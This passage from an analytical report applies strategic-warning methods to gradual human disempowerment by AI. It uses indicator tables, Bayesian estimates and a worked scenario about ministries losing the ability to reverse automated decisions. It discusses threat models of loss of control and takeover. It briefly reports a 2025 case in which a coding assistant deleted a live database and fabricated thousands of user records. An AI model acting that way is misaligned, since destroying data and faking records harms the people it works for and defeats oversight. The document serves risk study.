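Others doubt that the loss would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper, compared the loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which people do not generally regret. However, aristocrats lost power to other human beings, and their descendants could join those who gained it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more useful point for a warning office, which is that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. An office that counted all delegation as disempowerment would raise false alarms about ordinary arrangements, such as hiring an accountant.

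### No adversary's plan to discover

The American military defines an indicator as information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) quotes this definition before adapting it to AI. Gradual disempowerment does not fit the military definition well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the process as unintentional and involving many agents.

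Red team analysis is of little use here because there is no adversary to imitate. Indicator lists lose their items about an enemy's intentions, and better spying would not replace them because there is no written plan to find. The key assumptions check is unaffected. What-if analysis also remains usable if analysts treat each step as somebody's choice. For example, when a hospital manager who wants shorter queues buys a system that decides which patients to see first, the analysts ask who could have refused and what they would have lost by refusing.

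Jedlička's criticism also suggests adding resistance to the list of signs that the development is not coming. Examples might include successful strikes, enforced regulations, or customers who pay extra for a human service. An office that tracked only the spread of AI would repeat the omission he found in the scenarios.

If Davidson is right about a few people taking power, there is an adversary, and ordinary warning methods suit the problem much better. Analysts should keep this as a rival explanation and look for evidence that distinguishes it from a gradual shift that no one is directing. For example, they could ask whether anyone can name the people who set a system's objectives, and whether those people can still change them.

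### No event and no date

A what-if analysis normally begins with an event on a known date, such as a currency devaluation, but a gradual loss of human influence has no such date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded their authority.

When a shift in power is gradual, analysts can start a what-if from an observable threshold instead of an event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence) but leaves open how to assess it. The paper also divides permanent disempowerment into two conditions: people have lost their influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Analysts cannot observe the second condition directly, because it concerns every later year, but they can observe failed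 attempts to regain influence. For example, the threshold might be that a ministry is told to change a rule its AI system applies and fails to do so within ninety days. The what-if could then begin, "It is March 2036, and three ministries missed that deadline last year."

The threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department's staff can make all its decisions without AI today, and that this share falls by five percentage points a year. Retraining them would take six years, during which the share would keep falling, and below 40 per cent the department could not recover. The alarm then has to sound at

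40 + (5 × 6) = 70 per cent

which the department reaches after only six years, when most of its staff could still do the work. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies in a real institution. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, finding such tipping points is one of the three research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set. The other two are to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and to measure which interventions work.

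The key assumptions check does not require analysts to pick a date for the change. An office that repeats the check every two years and compares the lists of assumptions can see its confidence in one of them fall, even if nothing dramatic has happened in between.

### No past cases to count

No society has handed most of its work and decisions to machines, so analysts have no direct base rate. They can borrow one from comparable cases, such as aristocrats, kings or the citizens of oil states, but the choice of comparison can matter more than the evidence. An indicator strong enough to raise a probability from 2 to 14 per cent would raise another from 40 to 84 per cent, so two offices that agreed about the indicator but chose different comparisons could give their ministers opposite advice.

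The lack of past cases affects indicator lists most, because analysts must also guess each indicator's diagnostic value. What-if analysis is less affected because it sets probability aside. Analysts could look for base rates for single steps in a pathway. For example, historians could count how often governments that gave a function to contractors later took it back, or how often states that stopped depending on taxpayers reduced their citizens' rights. The office could combine these rates into an estimate for the whole pathway, but should publish it as a wide range, because every step relies on an analogy that may not hold for AI.

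### Analysts who rely on AI themselves

*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, highlights two promising uses of AI in warning work: tracking indicators of conflict and identifying possible outcomes and scenarios. These are the tasks of an indicator list and, in large part, of what-if analysis. AI systems could do both faster than people and with far more material. But if most analysts consult the same system, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

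Averaging several analysts' estimates helps much less when their errors are correlated. If *r* is the correlation between any two analysts' errors and *n* is the number of analysts, then

noise² of the average = noise² of one analyst × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If each analyst's estimate has noise of 20 percentage points, averaging four independent estimates reduces the squared noise from 400 to 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 because the analysts all began with the same model's draft, the squared noise falls only to 280, and adding more analysts would never bring it below 240.

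When analysts rely on the same AI tools, a key assumptions check is the most exposed technique, because it depends on someone in the room thinking differently. Everyone who uses the tools may assume that the tools would reveal a problem. An office could have some analysts list their premises or pathways before they open the tool, then compare that list with one made using the tool. It could also use models from different developers, although models trained on much the same text will share some errors.

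Davidson, by contrast, argues that a good AI adviser might notice a drift that people had missed. Both could be true, and comparing the lists would help an office find out. If the tool regularly found pathways that the unaided analysts had overlooked but later accepted as plausible, they would have reason to use it more.

### Figures that come from the companies

Companies that sell AI hold much of the evidence about how people use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied situational disempowerment, in which talking with an AI system may leave someone with a distorted view of reality or acting against their own values. The paper argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Economically important work could therefore gradually stop reflecting human values while a person still approves it. This makes records of ordinary conversations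 valuable, but the study used conversations with Claude, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, controls access to them.

A company's figures may be honest but carry little information. Suppose an office thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's customers have become dangerously dependent on its system. Because the company can choose which of several measures to publish, it would release a reassuring figure in 95 per cent of cases if dependence were low and in 80 per cent if it were high. A reassuring figure would therefore lower the office's estimate from 30 to 27 per cent. An outside auditor, using a measure agreed beforehand, might reach a reassuring result in 90 per cent of the low cases and 20 per cent of the high ones. A reassuring result from the auditor would lower the estimate from 30 to 9 per cent.

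An indicator list made up of company figures could therefore show no warning signs for years. The key assumptions check still works, because analysts can ask what the company would have published if the truth were worse, and a what-if analysis needs no company data. The best remedy would be to set the measures in advance, give outsiders access to the records and require the company to publish every result. If the company then stopped publishing one of the figures, that decision would be worth investigating.

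### Proposals to apply warning methods to AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, have already published a warning scheme for AI. They define indicators as behaviours that could signal a loss of control, and indications as documented cases of those behaviours. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of wrongly learned goals, and drift in a model's behaviour. Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when control mechanisms have failed and corrections do not work. At level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in systems in use.

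All seven indicators describe what an AI system does, so the scheme would stay at level 0 if people gradually surrendered their decisions while every AI system behaved perfectly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do distinguish losing control to AI in this way from losing control of an AI system. They illustrate both with the Soviet Union, whose citizens ceded property and free speech to a party that eventually nobody fully controlled.

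The levels also make double counting easy. One sign of level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database and then created more than 4,000 fake user records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. Those descriptions may be reasonable, but they all refer to one accident with one cause, so an office should not treat them as three independent warnings.

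Other proposals address the problem more directly but are less developed. According to 80,000 Hours, Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for human and AI influence in economic, cultural and political systems, along with plans for recognising warning signs. The Gradual Disempowerment Index project aims to track how much agency people are losing.

### What the regular AI reports measure

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a joint international estimate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and many governments nominate experts to advise him. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, the first edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss is close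 to gradual disempowerment. But the report reviews existing research, so it can track oversight from year to year only if someone else measures it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before their release. It focuses on what the models can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and on how well their safeguards resist misuse. METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

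Measurements of AI capabilities bear mainly on the premise that AI can replace people. If capabilities stopped improving, the thesis would become less likely. Rising capabilities are weaker evidence for it, because they would also rise if people delegated a great deal to AI but stayed in charge. Test scores do not show whether a minister can still overrule a system, whether the government still depends on taxing wages, or whether voters can still change what an institution does. Answering those questions would require studying ministries, companies and elections over many years.

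### Who would keep watch for decades

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group was one US body that could have kept such a watch. Every four or five years from 1997, it produced *Global Trends*, a report that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The last published edition came out in March 2021. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the group. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an essay republished by QOSHE, she laid off the staff and stopped an edition they had already drafted.

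ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation asserts that the draft violated professional tradecraft standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials suggested another motive to the *New York Times*, saying that material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without seeing the draft.

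ODNI named no successor to the group in the fact sheet. It also directed IARPA, which had run the forecasting tournaments, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. The National Intelligence Council survived and helped prepare the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) published in March, but the assessment mainly covers present dangers.

An intelligence agency would be awkwardly placed to track gradual disempowerment, because it mostly studies foreign countries, while much of the evidence would come from domestic institutions, some of which have power over its budget. A national statistical office might do better, since it already maintains long data series through changes of government, but someone else would have to interpret them.

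*Global Trends* lasted 28 years. If that implies a closure rate of one in 28 each year, a similar office has about a 34 per cent chance of surviving for thirty years. One closure is very little evidence for a rate, but on this estimate it would be risky to rely on a single office. With three offices, the chance that at least one survives is about 71 per cent, provided their closures are independent. They would not be independent under one government, so the offices should be in different countries or answer to different bodies. They should also publish their definitions, thresholds and raw figures, so that if one closes, another can continue its series.

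## A worked what-if: people lose the power to steer their institutions

This example applies the three techniques to gradual disempowerment, using an imaginary warning office funded jointly by several rich democracies. The office's thresholds and probabilities are also imaginary, but the readings from statistics agencies and companies are real, and most date from the second half of 2026.

### The line and its five assumptions

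The office writes down its analytic line that people in rich democracies will keep control of their institutions until at least the end of 2040, because states and firms depend on people. Staff give this a 90 per cent chance. The number is a guess, which they record now for comparison afterwards.

They then list five premises, and ask of each one whether people could stay in control if it were false.

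| Premise | Could people stay in control without it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue depends on human work | Yes, since voters who already have power may keep it, as Norway's did after it found oil | Taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue |
| Firms need human staff and managers | Yes, if firms still have to obey laws that people make | Hours worked fall while output grows |
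| Officials understand the systems they use | For a time, because they could switch off a system they did not understand | Officials cannot explain a decision when someone appeals |
| Voters can reverse a policy | No | A government orders a change and nothing happens |
| People can do without AI advice | Perhaps, if the advice is honest | A department stops working when the system is down |

Only the premise about voters is strictly necessary, and it comes close to repeating the line. The other four are reasons for believing it. The premises about taxes and staff describe the motive governments and firms have to listen to people, while those about understanding and advice concern whether anyone could act on what people want. The office's line covers only the motive, but a government could depend entirely on its citizens and still be unable to do what they ask.

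American firms still need workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hours worked in businesses outside farming rose 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose 2.3 per cent. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, almost exactly its average since 1947. If firms were replacing staff on a large scale, hours should be falling and output per hour growing unusually fast. But hours worked don't show who makes the decisions, because a manager can spend a full working day approving whatever a system recommends.

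The premise about advice is too broad. *Who's in Charge?* separates losing a skill from losing control, giving the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person can still go where they like. Similarly, a ministry that can't calculate pensions by hand has lost little if it can still change the pension rules. The office therefore narrows the premise to say that people can do without a system's advice when they are deciding whether to change that system.

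### Working back from December 2040

The office now assumes that the line was wrong. It is December 2040. Since 2035, the governments of at least twenty of thirty rich democracies have each tried three or more times to reverse a decision they had delegated to an AI system. Each time, the system was still deciding the same way a year later.

Staff start with the most recent failure. A party wins an election after promising to change how an AI system awards disability benefits. The new minister signs the order, and a year later the system is still applying the old rule. Perhaps nobody knew how to carry out the order, or the change did so much damage that the minister withdrew it, or the people running the system could ignore her without consequence.

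Any of these could happen once because a ministry was badly run. But twenty countries with different laws, parties and civil services are unlikely to fail repeatedly for unrelated reasons, so staff look for something the countries share, which is most likely their suppliers. If a few companies provide the systems for most governments, a change that one minister wants may require work on a model that thirty other ministries use, and the company may refuse. Suppliers did not appear in the five premises. The office can find out now which companies each ministry depends on and whether its contracts allow it to switch.

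Between 2031 and 2035, the alternative to the system must have disappeared. The people who used to award benefits have retired or changed jobs, and the ministry has stopped training replacements. The office's story uses a suitably ordinary trigger, a recession in 2031. A budget official has to explain why the ministry still pays 4,000 people to stay ready for work that a system already does, and decides not to keep them because that would mean cutting something voters would notice.

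For that cut to look sensible, the ministry must have come to trust the system between 2026 and 2030. The system begins as a pilot in which caseworkers check every recommendation. A caseworker who used to decide 20 cases a day now approves 240, which leaves two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Complaints fall, so nobody objects, and checking becomes a formality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general pattern, in which decisions to delegate may each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

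The caseworkers may also prefer it that way. *Who's in Charge?* found in Anthropic's own data that users who left feedback gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. These users were members of the public, not officials, but the finding is a reason for a ministry not to choose software by asking staff which product they enjoy using.

### A pathway through economic dependence

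In this pathway governments keep all their legal powers but cannot afford to use them.

1. Firms that let AI systems set prices and choose investments grow faster than their rivals.
2. Profits rise faster than pay, and households come to rely more on shares, often through their pensions.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from the same firms.
4. A government orders the firms to put people back in charge of some decisions. Share prices and tax receipts fall, and within weeks the government withdraws the order.

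The second step resembles what is already happening in the United States. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970. Domestic corporate profits before tax rose 23.4 per cent in a year and reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, compared with an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. Rising share prices have also increased many workers' retirement savings. Voters whose pensions depend on these companies have a reason to oppose any order that would reduce profits, even if they would like people to have more say.

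The fourth step is harder to explain. Voters might well accept a one-time fall in their pensions in return for regaining control of, say, how banks decide on loans. For the government to give in, voters must have expected the losses to continue or doubted that they would gain anything. Foreign competition could lead them to expect continuing losses, because firms in countries that made no such order would keep their advantage. So the office should ask which decisions a country could take back without its firms losing business abroad. Hospital triage and benefit payments probably qualify, but stock trading probably does not.

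Voters could also stop the process much earlier. Jason Draho of UBS, a Swiss bank, told the newspaper that a political backlash would start if workers' share of income kept falling sharply. The article says that frustration with rising costs helped the Democrats to big wins in the midterm elections of November 2026. Jedlička found this kind of resistance missing from the gradual scenarios. The wins show that American voters can still change who holds office, but the pathway fails only if the new officeholders can also change what institutions do.

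### A pathway through a state that needs nobody's consent

States have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Kolt's 1991 forecast that a coup in Moscow would fail relied on this possibility. A state with automated police, border guards and tax collectors would be less vulnerable to such refusals.

1. The government comes to raise more money from a few AI companies than from everyone's wages.
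2. The army, the police and the tax office can't recruit enough people, so they automate the posts.
3. The agencies that run these systems still report to ministers, but they need little help from ministers' staff or from the public.
4. A newly elected government orders an agency to change a system. The agency raises security objections, and the minister has nobody else to send.

The first step can happen without the others. Kıvanç (2026), in *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53*, reports International Labour Organization estimates of workers' share of national output. The share is 30.2 per cent in Saudi Arabia, 30.7 in Oman and 27.5 in Qatar, where rulers depend little on taxing wages. But it is also low in Ireland, at 29.6 per cent, and Ireland has been a democracy for a century. Multinational companies record large profits there, which lowers the workers' share without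 freeing governments from voters. In Germany the share is 62.9 per cent, so the "rich democracies" of the office's scenario start from very different positions.

The later steps matter more, but there are fewer ways to measure them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that repeated studies over time, or methods like those used to forecast time series, might then detect the process before its worst effects. Until someone does that work, the office can at least count the security service posts that people still hold.

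If a few people set the objectives of the agencies' systems and can still change those objectives, the office is watching a slow coup of the kind Davidson fears rather than an unintended drift.

The pathways have different consequences and call for different precautions. Under economic dependence, most people might be richer than today and receive faster service, but they could not choose to run things another way. A government could prepare by using several suppliers and running small trials to show that it can afford a reversal. In a state that needs nobody's consent, people would keep good services only as long as the agencies chose to provide them. A legal minimum number of human posts in the police and the army would help in that case, but do little about falling pension values.

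### Signs that neither is happening

For its second list, the office chooses five signs that the outcome is not coming.

- A government reverses an automated decision and the service carries on.
- Hours worked keep growing along with output.
- Households remain the main buyers of what firms produce.
- Departments pay to keep enough trained staff to run a service by hand, and practise doing it.
- Progress in AI stalls for several years.

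The last sign is on the list because Jedlička points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress, explicitly or implicitly, and both of the office's pathways make that assumption.

American readings for hours and household spending are reassuring at present. Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026) puts consumer spending at 67.6 per cent of gross domestic product in the third quarter of 2026. The share was less than half in 1944, when rationing and a savings campaign held spending down even though the government needed its citizens more than ever as soldiers and workers. A low share can therefore occur when a government depends heavily on its people. Spending can also be high when people have little influence, because households that live on dividends or state benefits still buy things but can't go on strike.

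Another difficulty is that almost everything looks normal in 2026 in both pathways. The office would expect good readings for hours and spending whether or not the country was in the early stages of either one, so these readings should hardly change its estimate yet. They will become more informative in the 2030s, when the pathways would produce different readings. A successful reversal is informative at any time because it tests the premise the line depends on.

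### Eight indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a range of measures but report no values for them. The measures include the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. The office adopts the spending measure but drops the legislation measure, because lobbying and coalition bargaining can make a law hard to understand even without AI.

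| What the office tracks | Who measures it | Threshold | Latest reading | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of output in US business outside farming | US Department of Labor | Below 48%, averaged over four quarters, before 2034 | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | Dominant firms, globalisation, weaker unions |
| Consumer spending as a share of US output | US Department of Commerce | Below 60% for four quarters | 67.6%, third quarter of 2026 | War, or a boom in business investment |
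| Taxes on wages as a share of all tax revenue | National finance ministries | 80, where 2026 = 100 | 100 by definition | A cut in income tax, or more pensioners |
| Conversations in which a user hands over many decisions | Anthropic (self-reported) | Above 0.2%, by the same method | Between 0.01% and 0.1%, December 2025 | Different users, or a change in the rating model |
| Large firms' spending that no person approves | Company auditors | 10% of purchases | None until the first audit | Automatic reordering of routine supplies |
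| Police, army and border posts held by people | National audit offices | 70, where 2026 = 100 | 100 by definition | Peace, budget cuts or too few recruits |
| Public services that can run for a month without AI | National audit offices | Fewer than 70% | None until the first drill | Staff who have not practised |
| Orders to change an automated rule that remain undone after ninety days | National audit offices | Three ministries in one year | None until the first count | Old software, or a contract dispute |

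The indicators closest to the outcome, at the bottom of the table, have no readings because they depend on drills, audits and counts that the office would have to organise. The official economic figures at the top are available every quarter, but they concern governments' and firms' motives to listen to people, not whether anyone can reverse a decision. An office that listed only indicators with existing data would have left out the most useful rows.

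Even a simple threshold, such as the one for the workers' share, takes thought to set. The office chose 48 per cent before 2034 so that the long-term decline alone would not set off the alarm. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), a newsletter, puts the same series at 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000. Since then the share has fallen by an average of about 0.7 per cent of its value a year, and much of that fall happened before today's AI systems existed. The recent fall has been faster, and FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page from the St Louis Federal Reserve's database, records a drop of 1.6 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The share would reach 48 per cent in about 2040 at the older pace, and in late 2032 at the pace of the past year.

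Reaching the threshold would not show that AI was replacing people. Hindustan Times reports that economists blame the fall in the workers' share on globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of very productive "superstar firms", as well as technology. Part of the recent boom in profits belongs to companies such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, so AI can reduce the workers' share by raising chip companies' profits before it takes over anyone's job. The office should also look at hours worked. If the share falls while hours hold steady, that suggests profits are booming, while falling hours would fit replacement better.

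Staff also have to name the exact series they use for labour's share of income. For the United States in 2026, they could find 53.0 per cent from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 55.8 per cent from the International Labour Organization, and 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. These series define pay and income differently. A warning threshold of "half" would already have been reached on the gross domestic income series but would be years away on the other two. All three count as one indicator because they measure the same pay in the United States.

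Revisions can mislead too. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for the second quarter at 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In November it put the third quarter at 53.0 per cent and called that the lowest. The agency had revised its figures back to 2021 in between, so the second quarter must now stand at 53.0 per cent or more. Someone comparing only the two press releases would wrongly conclude that the share had risen. The office should recalculate its threshold whenever the agency revises the series, and keep the old version on file. A single country's share can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. In Kıvanç's figures, Turkey's share fell from 40.2 per cent in 2016 to 26.1 in 2022, then rose to 36.9 in 2024.

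Anthropic's figure comes from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude over a week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated how far each user had handed over decisions, on a four-level scale from none to severe. "Severe" meant the user was outsourcing many decisions and actions in different parts of life, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were rated severe. The ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose test, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe could pass it.

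The study did find a rise over time, but only in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate or severe cases became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The researchers don't know why, though a different mix of people may have begun leaving feedback. The random sample avoids this problem but covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. To use the indicator, the office would need Anthropic to repeat the random sample every year with the same rating model. It would also want figures for officials, because the highest rates, at about 8 per cent for moderate or severe cases of any kind, were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and officials may use AI differently in their work.

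### Rising adoption and failed reversals

The office left out the most obvious measure, the share of firms that use AI, because rising adoption is not strong evidence of either pathway. Both pathways begin with firms and ministries adopting AI, but adoption would almost certainly also rise if people stayed firmly in charge, because AI would still be useful. The office started with a 10 per cent chance of the 2040 outcome, and staff estimate the other figures.

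| Indicator | Chance of seeing it if control is slipping | Chance if it is not | Diagnostic value | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More firms use AI than a year ago | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| Three ministries miss the ninety-day deadline in a year | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |

Even if staff wrongly treated ten annual rises in a row as independent, the estimate would reach only about 14 per cent. The measure is more useful when it fails to rise. If adoption stalled, which has a 1 per cent chance if the scenario comes true and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, the estimate would drop to about 2 per cent.

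The same reasoning applies if a developer publishes the share of its research that AI systems lead. The figure would be self-reported, and it would rise even if researchers could still stop or redirect the work whenever they liked. It would be more useful if the developer also reported how often staff had overruled the systems and what happened when they did.

Missed deadlines are much stronger evidence, but weaker than the table suggests if the 5 per cent figure is too low. Governments were often late with computer projects before they used AI. If old software and contract disputes would make three ministries miss the deadline in 20 per cent of ordinary years, the diagnostic value falls to 3 and the estimate rises only to 25 per cent. The office can check this straight away by counting how often ministries took more than ninety days to change a rule in their older, simpler systems. It should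 also look for a common cause. If one supplier's faulty update delayed all three ministries, the delays count as one failure, not three, although the shared supplier would be worth reporting.

Ministries will learn to pass the test if they can choose which orders count. An auditor should pick the rule at random and check that the system's decisions change afterwards.

### The estimate afterwards

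The exercise raised two questions that the office's list of premises had not: which suppliers the ministries share, and who decides to stop paying for trained staff as a fallback. The office can ask the ministries both questions now, while the staff are still there.

It also exposed a flaw in the outcome the office had chosen. Staff defined the loss of control by failed attempts, but in a state that needs nobody's consent, governments might stop attempting anything. The count of failed orders would then be zero, which would reassure the office. The office therefore has to count attempts as well as failures. If attempts fell, people could be content with the systems or could have given up, and the office could find out which only by asking them.

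Three failures also would not show that the loss was permanent, because a government might succeed on the fourth attempt after finding a new supplier or rebuilding its staff.

The exercise has not made the probability any clearer. Each pathway has four steps, and staff disagree about how likely each step is. If the most sceptical gives every step a 20 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the pathway's probability is 0.16 per cent. If the most worried gives every step 70 per cent, it is 24 per cent, which is 150 times higher. Both could endorse the same paper, and there are no past cases to show whose figure is closer. The office leaves its estimate at 10 per cent, because staff have not yet checked for the signs they identified, and publishes the two extreme figures beside it.
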